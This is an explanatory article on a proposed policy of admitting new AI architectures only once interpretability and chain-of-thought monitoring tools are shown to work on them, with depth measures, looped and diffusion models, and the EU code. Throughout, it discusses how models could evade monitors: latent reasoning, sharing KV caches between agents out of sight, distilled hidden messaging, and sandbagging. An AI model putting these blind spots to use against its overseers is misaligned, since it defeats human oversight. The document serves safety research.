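# Staged admission of new AI architectures as safety tools are validated on them

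## What it means to admit an AI architecture, and why safety tools depend on it

Staged admission is a proposed rule that developers may build advanced AI systems only on architectures from a permitted set. A new architecture joins the set once tests have shown that the methods for understanding, monitoring and safely training AI systems also work on it. The rule covers successors designed by AI systems as well as those designed by people. No government or company appears to have a complete scheme in force, though researchers and an industry body have proposed parts of one.

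An architecture here is the whole computation a model performs when it runs, including any loops and whatever passes from one step to the next. It excludes the training data and the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this broadly. It compares Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, two Google DeepMind models that share an underlying transformer. They count as different architectures under this definition because Gemma 4 writes text one piece at a time, while DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block and revises it over many passes.

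### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens before transforming the result. The model uses the last token's vector from the top layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks one and appends it to the text, and the stack runs again for the next token.

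Within a single run, information only moves up through the layers, so a model with 48 layers gets 48 successive rounds of processing per token. A problem that needs more rounds cannot be solved in one run. The model can get around this limit by writing a partial result into the text as a token, which enters at the first layer on the next run. Reasoning models rely on this heavily. They write out a chain of thought before answering and use it as working memory.

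In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that if long reasoning has to pass through text, overseers can read at least some of it. They caution that a model might write only the harmless part of its reasoning or use words in a private sense, although training on human writing pushes it towards ordinary language. They also distinguish a model that must think out loud, because the task is too long for one run, from a model that merely tends to. Only the first case depends on the architecture, and it is more reliable because a tendency can disappear with a change in training.

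Several newer designs let a model do more computation before it writes anything. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before producing a token. In *Looped Transformers*, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) write the basic step as h<sub>r+1</sub> = F(h<sub>r</sub>), where h is the model's internal state and F is the repeated block of layers. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) point out that one such model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, runs its 48 layers four times, which gives it the depth of a 192-layer model.

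A text diffusion model such as DiffusionGemma starts from a block of random tokens and refines all of them together over repeated steps. Between steps it passes along the current draft and a set of vectors that people cannot read directly.

Latent reasoning, or neuralese, is reasoning that a model does in its vectors instead of in text. Some architectures are built for it, for instance by feeding a vector back in as the next input where an ordinary model would have written a word. Looping and diffusion can each allow it too, though how much depends on the details.

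### What each safety tool assumes

The three broad kinds of safety tools are methods for reading a model's internal states, methods for testing and monitoring its behaviour, and training meant to make it behave well. Each relies on assumptions about the model's architecture, which rarely need stating while all leading models have much the same architecture.

The logit lens is a simple tool for reading a model's internal states. A researcher takes a vector from partway through the computation, applies the operation the model uses at the end to score possible next tokens, and sees which tokens score highest. The result is meaningful only if vectors in the middle of the computation are laid out roughly like those at the end. In DiffusionGemma, a particular design choice pushes the vectors that pass between steps towards that layout, and Engels and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily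 on such choices. On a model built without them, the tool would still print a list of words, and a researcher would have no obvious sign that the list was meaningless.

Monitoring has a different weakness, which is that it can only catch reasoning the model writes down. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often a second language model, that reads the first model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. Korbak and colleagues recount that such monitoring has caught models writing phrases like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Looping lets a model take more reasoning steps before it writes anything, but it is hard to tell from the architecture alone how much that matters in practice. Wang and colleagues found that extra loops made reasoning harder to monitor on some tasks when the prompt told the model to hide something, yet looped models were not systematically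 harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. Results like these are a good reason to test a design before trusting it or ruling it out.

Suppose a developer's safety training teaches a model to begin its reply to any dangerous request with a refusal. In a model that writes from left to right, the refusal is fixed once written, and the model computes every later word with the refusal already there. A diffusion model works on a whole block of text at once, so later words can influence earlier ones, and a partly formed harmful answer further down could in principle alter the opening. The training might still work, but the developer could not be sure of that from experience with left-to-right models alone.

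### From an early warning to a rule

In their 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues listed four ways developers could lose the ability to monitor chains of thought. Three concerned training, such as rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good. The fourth was novel architectures, because a model that reasons in its vectors might not need to put any of its thoughts into words. They suggested only that developers consider whether to go ahead with a design that lacks a monitorable chain of thought and, if they deploy it, explain the decision in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model's release.

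The closest existing statement of staged admission came a few months later, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The paper advised developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need written reasoning for long problems, "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". This advice contains the main parts of the proposal, a default set of designs and a condition for expanding it. But it is not binding, and the Forum added that other considerations might override it. The Forum also named no test for "similar" and nobody to apply one. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has proposed another part, that companies disclose enough about their architectures for outside scientists to judge how much complex reasoning could happen out of sight.

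Staged admission would make the preference a requirement. Capable systems would stay on vetted designs, and anyone who wanted to use a new design would have to show that the safety tools work on it. A lack of known failures would not be enough, because a design nobody has studied has no known failures.

Admitting an architecture would certify that if a model with that architecture had dangerous abilities or aims, the tools would reveal them about as well as they do on a reference architecture, meaning one already admitted. It would not certify that any particular model is safe. Ordinary transformers would be admitted first only because developers already use them and have tried their tools on them. Transformers never passed such a test, and monitoring misses things on them too.

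### When AI systems design the architecture

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that human experts usually need months to design a leading architecture. The team's own system, ASI-Arch, uses language models to propose a design, write the code, train a small model and study the result before trying again. They tested it on linear attention, a family of methods that combine information across tokens with less computation than the transformer's attention. It ran 1,773 experiments on models of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the candidates beat the baseline, a human design called DeltaNet. The team retrained about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. The number of such discoveries grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, so more computing power would probably have produced more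 of them.

Other groups have had similar results. Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, report that a team of AI agents produced 1,162 new designs, 1,062 of which were verified by training. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, gave sixteen agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a total of 80 research attempts. The agents produced 63 designs that reached evaluation, and the best of them still beat its human-designed baseline in every category when scaled up to 1.3 billion parameters.

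For staged admission, the criteria these searches optimised matter more than the number of designs they found. ASI-Arch gave equal weight to prediction error, benchmark scores and a language model's ratings of qualities such as elegance, efficiency and novelty. Liu and colleagues scored designs on prediction, common-sense reasoning and retrieving information from long texts, and required each training step to take less than 1.2 times as long as the baseline's. Neither search scored designs on whether people could interpret or monitor them.

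A side experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that qualities left out of the score can get worse. When they rewarded the agents for prediction alone, the winning design did much better on one of the two prediction tests, but it retrieved information less accurately than the design from the broader search (26.7 per cent against 29.8). Monitorability could decline in the same way without anyone intending it.

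These studies support only limited conclusions, because the models were tiny by commercial standards and none of them shows a search drifting towards hidden reasoning. Before accepting a design, ASI-Arch even checked that changing later tokens left the internal states for earlier tokens unchanged, which would rule out the two-way influence found in text diffusion. An automated search can evidently enforce an architectural rule when somebody writes one in, and a permitted set could serve as such a rule.

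The larger worry is that a model built on an unvetted architecture could design and train its successor. AI systems already work on more than architecture. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents the same 1,773-round search alongside AI-designed methods for selecting training data and for reinforcement learning. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter stating, according to a summary by the think tank IFP, that those companies were close to fully automating AI research and development. If the safety tools fail on the model doing the designing, people cannot properly check its work, including its successor's safety training. One early choice of architecture could then cause overseers to lose control of several generations of models. Keeping successors on vetted designs is meant to prevent this.

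### Between a ban and free adoption

A permanent ban on opaque designs would be simpler to state, and perhaps to enforce, but it would exclude a new design even after safety tools worked on it. The excluded design might even be easier to oversee than today's transformers. Korbak and colleagues, who favour monitoring chains of thought, raised a related concern that a firm commitment to preserve them in their present form might hinder better safety methods. A forum proposal, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, would set no rule about design and would let companies use a model internally only if it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it.

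Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a far more restrictive treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a level that some published models already exceed, and would restrict research into better algorithms, potentially for decades. Their reasoning is a serious challenge to staged admission. They hold that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, proving that today's tools carry over to a new design shows only that the new design is as badly supervised as the old one. Staged admission can only stop a change of architecture from making oversight worse, so anyone who thinks present oversight is already far too weak will need a different or additional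 policy.

Developers can now adopt new architectures largely as they please, and they have real reasons to like this. Le and colleagues describe an experiment in which a 12-layer block run twice scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for a model with 24 separate layers, though the looped model was somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. More reasoning from a smaller model is worth a lot of money. But outsiders may learn of a change late or by accident. Hashim (2026) writes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the public first heard GPT-6 Astra might use looping when an anonymous source said so in a news report.

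### The procedure in outline

Nobody runs such a procedure, so this example is invented. A developer's permitted design is a transformer with 48 layers, and the developer's AI research agents propose running the middle 24 layers four times. Each token would then get 24 + 4 × 24 = 120 rounds of processing instead of 48.

Admission starts with a trigger, a rule for deciding which changes need review. A change that lets the model compute two and a half times as long before writing anything would probably need review, while new training data would not. One candidate measure for the trigger is opaque serial depth, which *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines as the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps.

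The developer then trains a looped model and an ordinary one, as alike as possible in size and training data, and tests its safety tools on both. For example, it might plant the same hidden flaw in each model and check whether the tools find it equally often.

Next, someone has to judge the design against a standard fixed before the results came in. They could refuse the design, ask for more tests or admit it provisionally.

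Provisional admission would allow limited use while evidence accumulates. The developer might run the looped model only inside the company, keep it below a set size, and not use it to design successors. This stage exists because a laboratory comparison would miss the failures that show up only in larger models or in real work.

If the tools keep working, the looped design gains full admission. It joins the permitted set, other developers may build on it under the same conditions, and it can become a reference architecture for later designs.

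The last stage is withdrawal, which is needed because evidence about an architecture can become outdated. Engels and colleagues caution that extensive reinforcement learning aimed only at correct outcomes might make a model's internal vectors much harder to read, even if the design stays the same. If that happened to the looped model, the developer would have to stop building on it and return to the 48-layer transformer. Switching back would be manageable during provisional use, but much harder after several generations of successors had used the looped design.

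## Deciding when a design counts as new

Developers often change the design of a large model. They widen its layers, replace one normalisation step with another, or lengthen its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Few of these changes affect whether people can follow what the model is doing, and reviewing them all would halt architecture research. Without any review, though, the permitted set would be meaningless, because a developer can describe almost any design as a variation on an older one.

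Exempting small experiments would reduce the number of reviews. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), for instance, covers only general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. Above such a threshold, developers still need a criterion for identifying the design changes that matter, preferably before they pay for a full training run. The most developed candidate is opaque serial depth.

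### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is based on circuit depth, a concept from complexity theory, the study of how much work different problems require. It doesn't rely on counting layers because there is no agreed definition of a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a normalisation step could count as a layer or as part of one, and that an attention layer is arguably deeper than a simple linear one. A developer could also reduce the layer count by relabelling the parts.

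A circuit breaks a computation into simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations from an input to an output. This is the number of steps that must happen one after another, however many processors share the work. Adding up eight numbers takes seven additions but a depth of only three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. A sum of n numbers needs a depth of log<sub>2</sub> n, rounded up.

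For a network that computes a function f, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define

Depth(f) = min<sub>C</sub> max<sub>P in C</sub> length(P),

where C is any circuit that computes f and P is any path through it. The minimum makes the result depend on what the network computes and not on how somebody wrote the code. The definition also limits the size of C to a polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that limit, an enormous lookup table could store the answer to every possible input and give any function a low depth.

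Opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest computation between points marked as interpretable, such as the tokens a model writes. An ordinary transformer that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning has the opaque serial depth of a single forward pass, because each token is an interpretable point.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is practically impossible, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Bounds worked out by hand for four Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Upper bounds suit a gate because any error is on the side of caution. If the bound is below the threshold, the minimum depth must be too, but a bound above the threshold may only mean that nobody has yet found a shallow enough circuit.

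Theory gives some reason to care about depth. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain problems that computers can otherwise solve in reasonable time, such as planning a series of decisions when the outcomes are partly random. A model of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning between one token and the next. But these results describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they do not establish the specific depth at which a model becomes dangerous.

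### When text counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points in the computation count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. Researchers can test whether the information at a point lets people answer questions about the model's reasoning, which requires a trained model. They can also look at what training encouraged the model to put there. In September 2026, Redwood Research turned the second idea into a more specific measure called NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) sets out the measure's conditions for treating a point as readable.

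In pre-training, a model learns to predict material that people made, which can include code, images and audio as well as prose. This is why the model's tokens mean roughly what people mean by them. An output counts as readable only if it got its meaning this way.

The developer may not then expand the range of outputs. This excludes COCONUT, a latent reasoning method from Meta, and methods that blend several tokens into one vector. It also excludes abstract chain of thought, in which a model learns to reason with extra tokens that have no set meaning in any human language.

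The developer also may not change the model so that familiar tokens stand for a different type of data. Redwood illustrates this with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal vectors into text and the text back into vectors. A developer could put one between the steps of a latent reasoning model and point out that everything now passes through English, but that English might be an arbitrary code, because training would have shaped it to preserve the vectors.

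A further condition is that backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust a network's weights to improve its results, may not run from later stages of the computation back through the token. Otherwise, training could turn the token into whatever signal was most useful to the next stage, whether or not people could read it. The authors think the other conditions already imply this one.

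These rules give some similar-looking designs very different depths. LLaDA, a text diffusion model, passes only tokens from one step to the next, so each step starts from readable text and the depth stays low. DiffusionGemma also passes vectors, so Redwood adds up the depth of its steps and classes it as a high-depth design. Mamba carries a hidden state from token to token, but a mathematically equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel, so its depth is only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's.

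### A worked example

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log<sub>2</sub> d⌉ + ⌈log<sub>2</sub> S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token) and S is the context length in tokens. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up". Most of the depth comes from large sums. Each layer performs several sums whose size depends on the width, which accounts for the first term, and attention adds up information from across the context, which accounts for the second. The 17 covers the rest: 7 for sums within an attention head of about 128 numbers, 2 because one part of each layer is usually four times as wide as the others, and 8 for smaller operations.

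A hypothetical model has 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2<sup>13</sup>) and a context of 262,144 tokens (2<sup>18</sup>). Each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 18 + 17 = 87, so the model has a total depth of 60 × 87 = 5,220. The table applies the same formula to some possible changes. A looped design multiplies the depth by the number of loops, and latent reasoning multiplies it by the number of reasoning steps.

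| Change to the example model | NLS depth | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,220 | 1 |
| Double the context length | 5,280 | 1.01 |
| Double the width | 5,460 | 1.05 |
| Run all layers three times | 15,660 | 3 |
| Run all layers four times | 20,880 | 4 |
| Reason for 1,000 latent steps | 5,220,000 | 1,000 |

Routine enlargements barely register, while the changes that worry safety researchers stand out. That is roughly what a trigger should do.

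A model's calculated depth depends on the method used. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 5,728 from an automatic calculator and 4,490 by hand. Redwood got 1,954, partly because its definition lets a single operation do more and partly because it looked harder for shortcuts. A rule would therefore have to specify the method as well as the threshold. Redwood recommends that companies with secret architectures report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both.

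### Checking a design before training

None of these calculations requires a trained model. The automatic calculator, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues released publicly, works from the code that defines the network. It runs in a few seconds, while a careful calculation by hand can take several hours, but its answers for the Gemma 3 models were about 28 per cent too high. It gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma 3 model with a similar number of active parameters. A departure from the usual design can therefore also lower depth.

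NLS depth requires a little more information, because the conditions for readable text depend on the training recipe and on how the developer plans to run the model, but all of this is available in advance. An automated search could calculate the depth of each candidate and discard or flag the deep ones before training them. Tests of monitorability come after the developer has spent the money and the model exists.

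The calculation covers the whole system that does the reasoning, so a developer could set off the trigger without changing the network. An agent that keeps written notes for later use has the same depth as one without notes. But if the developer lets the agent store internal vectors and read them back, the depth grows with the longest chain of such memories. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that they could not set a limit on this depth from the size of the model and its context alone.

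### Setting the threshold

The simplest rule would be an absolute ceiling on NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues report that no model that reasons in text and has publicly downloadable weights has a depth above 17,000. The latent reasoning model in the table has a depth about 300 times that. Looping is much harder to catch with a ceiling. Running all 60 layers three times stays under it, as does the invented design described earlier, which ran the middle 24 of its 48 layers four times. With the width and context used here, that looping would raise the design's depth from 4,176 to 10,440.

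A ratio to an already permitted design would catch both and would be unlikely to catch ordinary growth, which is slow. Redwood finds that depth in open-weight models has risen with roughly the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Under standard scaling advice, active parameters grow with the square root of training compute, so depth grows with its eighth root. Training compute for leading models has risen about fivefold a year, which implies that depth rises by a factor of 5<sup>1/8</sup>, or about 1.22, each year and doubles every three to four years.

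One could require review whenever a design reaches twice the depth of its reference architecture. A design that runs every layer twice would need review immediately, while routine scaling would take years to reach that depth. The factor of two is only an example, since nobody has shown that safety tools tend to fail at that point or work reliably below it.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the factor. If the rule compared each design with its immediate predecessor, four redesigns, each 1.5 times as deep as the last, would multiply depth by about five without any reaching the threshold. The rule therefore has to compare each design with the last one that passed a full review. Even an accurate comparison can mislead if the baseline is old. OpenAI's chief scientist said that GPT-6 Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Redwood thinks it could still be two or three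 times that of the company's other recent models.

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a cumulative trigger of this kind for safety tests. Its hypothetical developer runs a light set of evaluations at points such as each doubling of effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. A doubling counts whether it comes from one large change or twenty small ones.

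A long series of small adjustments could gradually make an interpretability tool less accurate without changing the design's depth. The straightforward remedy is to repeat the tests on a schedule as well as when a design crosses a threshold. Redwood Research suggests regular outside reviews of monitorability, perhaps every six months.

### What depth misses

NLS depth leaves out most effects of post-training, in which developers use methods such as reinforcement learning to improve a pre-trained model's behaviour and abilities. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a chain of thought into gibberish, every token still counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want an answer before training begins. Redwood considered requiring that the reasoning stay legible, but was weakly against it. Developers might respond by training the chain of thought to look like clean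 English, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, creates a related loophole. A developer could train a powerful model on an unvetted design, then use its outputs to train a model with a permitted design. The second model would have low depth but might inherit behaviours it could not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought, an example Redwood gives. Redwood wants companies to disclose when they distil from high-depth models. A permitted set would probably need to cover the teacher model as well as the student.

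Some designs could also make oversight harder without adding depth. LLaDA counts as shallow, but Redwood suspects that text diffusion models of its type will reason less legibly than ordinary language models because they revise a whole passage at once. A looped model that runs 60 layers twice can have the same depth as an ordinary model with 120 separate layers, but tools built for separate layers might fail on it. These cases call for a list of changes that need review whatever the depth, which might include writing text in a new order, reusing the same layers, and passing any new kind of information between steps. Redwood suggests a similar but narrower trigger, for "qualitatively new techniques for scaling serial depth".

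The measure can also raise false alarms. By Redwood's account, it rates DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, too high. Each of the model's 61 layers runs a repetitive balancing procedure twice, and each run adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. The procedure takes in only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it could not hide dangerous reasoning. Without it, the longest remaining path is 25 per cent shorter. Kimi-K3, another open-weight model, is a harder case. A newer form of attention raises its depth, which Redwood finds somewhat concerning, though less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

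The measure can still be useful despite errors like these. A developer could show that a calculation that takes little compute and has no learned parameters is harmless while revealing little else about the design, and a later version of the measure might give less weight to steps that do little of the computation. But because such errors occur, crossing a threshold should lead to a review rather than automatic refusal.

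A more serious gap concerns groups of models that exchange internal states. A transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. One agent could pass parts of this cache to another, allowing the two to communicate without writing anything. If the receiving model uses the results at the same layers that produced them, the longest chain of operations hardly grows, even with thousands of agents. Redwood acknowledges that sharing caches could allow worrying communication with only a small increase in depth.

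It proposes a second measure for such cases, the total computation in any group of models that interact through something other than readable tokens. This total also rises quickly as ordinary models grow, so it is mainly useful for detecting very large jumps. For a permitted set, it may be simpler to review any design that adds a new channel for passing vectors between models.

### Measuring ability instead of depth

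A different trigger would be based on what models can do without written reasoning. Under Redwood's proposal, a company would give a model tasks that it must answer immediately, with no chain of thought, and compare the results with its overall ability. The company could measure both on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It would then check whether a design change raises the score without chain of thought by more than the historical trend would predict.

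Suppose, for illustration, that a ten-point gain in overall performance has usually come with a five-point gain on tasks done without written reasoning. A new design that matches those gains follows the trend, but one that gains ten points overall and twelve without written reasoning does much more of its work without writing it down. It would need review even if the design looked shallow on paper.

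This test is closer to what overseers care about, and it would avoid some of the errors described above. It would flag DeepSeek's balancing procedure only if the procedure made the model better at silent reasoning. It could also detect effects of training. Researchers have trained models to do several steps of a written chain of thought in a single run, which does not change NLS depth but should raise scores on tasks without written reasoning.

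The drawback is that somebody has to train a model and then get it to show what it can do. Redwood warns that a model may not use its full ability when told to answer at once, or may deliberately underperform. Extra training on similar tasks can overcome this, but too much may teach the model new abilities. For a very different architecture, it may be unclear which methods of drawing out ability are fair.

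The two triggers suit different stages of development. A developer could calculate depth while a design exists only as code, then train small versions and measure how well they perform without written reasoning before committing to a large one. Either result could send the design to review. Because projections from small models may be wrong, the developer would have to repeat the performance test at full size.

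### The European test for similar models

The European Union has a rule for deciding when a new model is similar enough to an old one to need less scrutiny. The rule is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety section is relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

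The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows a developer to class a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, such as loss of control, only if the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur. The model must also score no higher than the reference on light tests of general and risk-specific ability, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Finally, there must be "no known differences in the model's capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations" that could foreseeably materially increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased.

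If a model qualifies for a given risk, its developer need not arrange for independent outsiders to evaluate that risk or give such evaluators free access once the model is on the market. The developer also need not publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer may also skip the report's six-monthly updates.

Whether a model's architecture is similar to an earlier one or new does not by itself decide whether the model qualifies for this relief. The rule mentions architecture only in its definition of a reference model, which requires the developer to have "sufficient visibility" into features such as "relevant architectural details". METR's template is stricter on this point than the Code it draws on, because it adds "architectural" to the list of differences that a developer must consider.

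That omission matters for staged admission. Suppose a developer replaces an ordinary transformer with a latent reasoning model that gets the same benchmark scores. Ability tests would not detect the change, because they measure what a model can do, not whether people can see how it does it. The developer could still conclude that hidden reasoning weakens its safety measures or creates a new way for the model to cause harm, and the Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty. But a condition about "known differences" is easiest to meet when nobody has studied the design, because no differences are known yet.

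The Code handles gradual drift better. A reference model must either predate the chapter or have completed the full risk assessment, so a model that relied on lighter treatment presumably cannot serve as the reference for the next one. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

Elsewhere, the chapter lists examples of relevant information for developers to report, including novel designs that materially improve efficiency or capability and any sign that a model's chain of thought has become less legible. Developers normally send this report to the EU's AI Office when they put the model on the market, long after choosing its design.

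METR's template comes closer to setting a condition for admitting new architectures. Under the template, developers of models that could sabotage a company's own safety work should avoid large-scale training of architectures that allow reasoning in latent space that can't be monitored. If competition makes such a design necessary, the developer should publicly disclose its capabilities and risks and develop interpretability methods that can monitor it.

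## Whether interpretability tools work on the new design

When a design triggers a review, the developer has to show that its interpretability tools, the methods for reading a model's internal states, still work on it. This could mean that the tools run and produce output, that the output is true of the model, or that accurate output helps people catch problems they would otherwise have missed. Running is no evidence for admission, because a tool can run without errors on a model it misreads. A reviewer needs evidence that the output is accurate and that it has helped people catch problems.

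An interpretability tool can run on a new architecture without giving reliable readings. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used two tools to read the vectors inside Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters, as it worked on simple arithmetic such as (9 + 8) × 2. The logit lens turns a vector straight into likely next tokens, while the coda lens first sends the vector through Huginn's last two layers. Huginn loops over four layers. After the fourth, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 from the same vector. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly numbers and the coda lens gave vague words such as "clarification". An auditor with only one of these tools would have had output at every layer but no warning about which layers to distrust.

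Lu and colleagues also looked for signs that Huginn solves sums step by step internally. They found few, but note that their tools could have missed subtler reasoning. If nobody has validated a tool on a design, finding nothing may mean only that the tool doesn't work on that design.

### How DiffusionGemma passes information between steps

The June 2026 study of DiffusionGemma by Engels and colleagues is probably the most thorough check of an unfamiliar design so far. Gemma 4 26B A4B was a natural reference architecture for the study, because Google DeepMind adapted it to build DiffusionGemma.

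DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens called canvases. It processes the prompt once, fills the canvas with random tokens and then repeats a denoising step up to 48 times. In each step:

1. The transformer processes all 256 positions together, and every position can draw on every other. For each position it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. A sampling program picks a token for each position. It keeps the picks with the least uncertainty and replaces the rest with new random tokens. Nothing is final, because the next step reconsiders every position.
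3. The model also computes a self-conditioning vector for each position and passes it to the next step along with the canvas.

The self-conditioning vector is a weighted average,

s = Σ<sub>v</sub> p(v) e(v),

where p(v) is the probability of token v, and e(v) is its embedding, the vector that represents v at the model's input. The token on the canvas records one choice, while s blends all the options. If the model gives "nine" a probability of 0.5 and "twelve" 0.4, both leave a trace in s, and so do thousands of tokens with tiny probabilities. In principle, a model could use those tiny probabilities as a private code.

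Engels and colleagues calculated the opaque serial depth of Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, the longest run of computation between readable points, for a context of about 256,000 tokens. The upper bound for Gemma 4 was 21,235. For DiffusionGemma it was 608,016, 28.6 times as much, if nobody can read what passes between steps. If people can read it, the longest unreadable stretch is a single step and the bound falls to 23,571, 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The 608,016 figure assumes the model runs all 48 steps. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the figure to about a third.

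DiffusionGemma is either drastically different from the reference architecture or very close to it, depending on whether those vectors are readable. Their readability can't be calculated from the design.

### Cutting the vectors down to a few tokens

Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors to see whether performance would fall. At each position they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and spread the remainder evenly over all the others, which would erase any code in the tiny probabilities. The altered model matched the unmodified one on benchmarks of coding, mathematics and science when they kept only eight tokens per position, and also when they kept only tokens with a probability of at least 3 per cent.

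This is good evidence because it tests which information the model needs, not just what a tool outputs. The test was also fairly harsh, since the model had not been trained on such evenly spread probabilities and might have done worse for that reason alone. But the result is an average over benchmarks, so erasing the information could still hurt performance on particular problems. The model might also use the erased information for something the benchmarks don't measure.

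Even a few surviving tokens could be a code if they were unrelated to the text. The team therefore ran the model on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and sorted the surviving tokens by their relation to the finished answer. The team counted a token as explained if it matched the final token at its own position or at any position within ten places of it. They also counted a token if it was close in meaning to one of those final tokens, meaning among the 50 nearest in another Gemma model's embeddings.

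Under the 3 per cent rule, these categories covered more than 85 per cent of the tokens even in the first steps. The model apparently passes along mostly its current guesses at the text. Under the eight-token rule, many tokens remained unexplained, especially in late steps, when the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one token and the other seven are probably noise. Engels and colleagues say they cannot rule out that these tokens carry reasoning, which makes the 3 per cent rule the safer basis for calling the vectors readable.

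The sorting was lenient, because with 21 positions in range and 50 neighbours for each, roughly a thousand different tokens could count as explained at any one place. A token that is a guess at the final text can also serve another purpose. The study describes the argument as "not airtight".

In an admission procedure, a developer could first calculate depth as if the vectors were unreadable. That result would send DiffusionGemma to review, where the developer could offer an experiment like this one as evidence.

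Despite success between steps, Engels and colleagues report that they struggled to get the logit lens working well on the layers within a step. They suggest that a lens with some fitting might do better. A developer would therefore have to specify both which model a tool works on and where in that model it works.

### Reasoning in an unfamiliar order

Even if people can read each draft, they may not understand how the model gets from one draft to the next. Engels and colleagues treat that understanding as a separate kind of transparency and explore it through case studies.

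In one example, researchers asked the model to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, the model predicted with near certainty that the answer would end by position 55, though it had not yet settled on most of the words. The finished answer was 50 tokens long. When writing code, the model often settled on the main logic before the variables and comments above it.

In another, they asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. By the fourth step, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the square roots of the two endpoints further down the canvas, and the answer changed to 8. The reasoning helped produce the answer, even though it comes after the answer in the finished text. An ordinary transformer cannot use reasoning it writes later to change an earlier answer.

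An earlier draft of the same answer held two versions of the sentence at once, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, most likely 12. Engels and colleagues call this sequence smearing and find it somewhat concerning because a model could use it to explore several lines of thought in parallel. Here the versions differed mainly in spacing, and the team found no convincing case where they differed much in meaning.

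The most important example for monitoring involved a Fibonacci-like sequence, in which each term depends on earlier ones. The prompt told the model to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. Sometimes the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 was a necessary step in the computation, but it appears only in the intermediate drafts, so someone who reads just the finished text would miss it.

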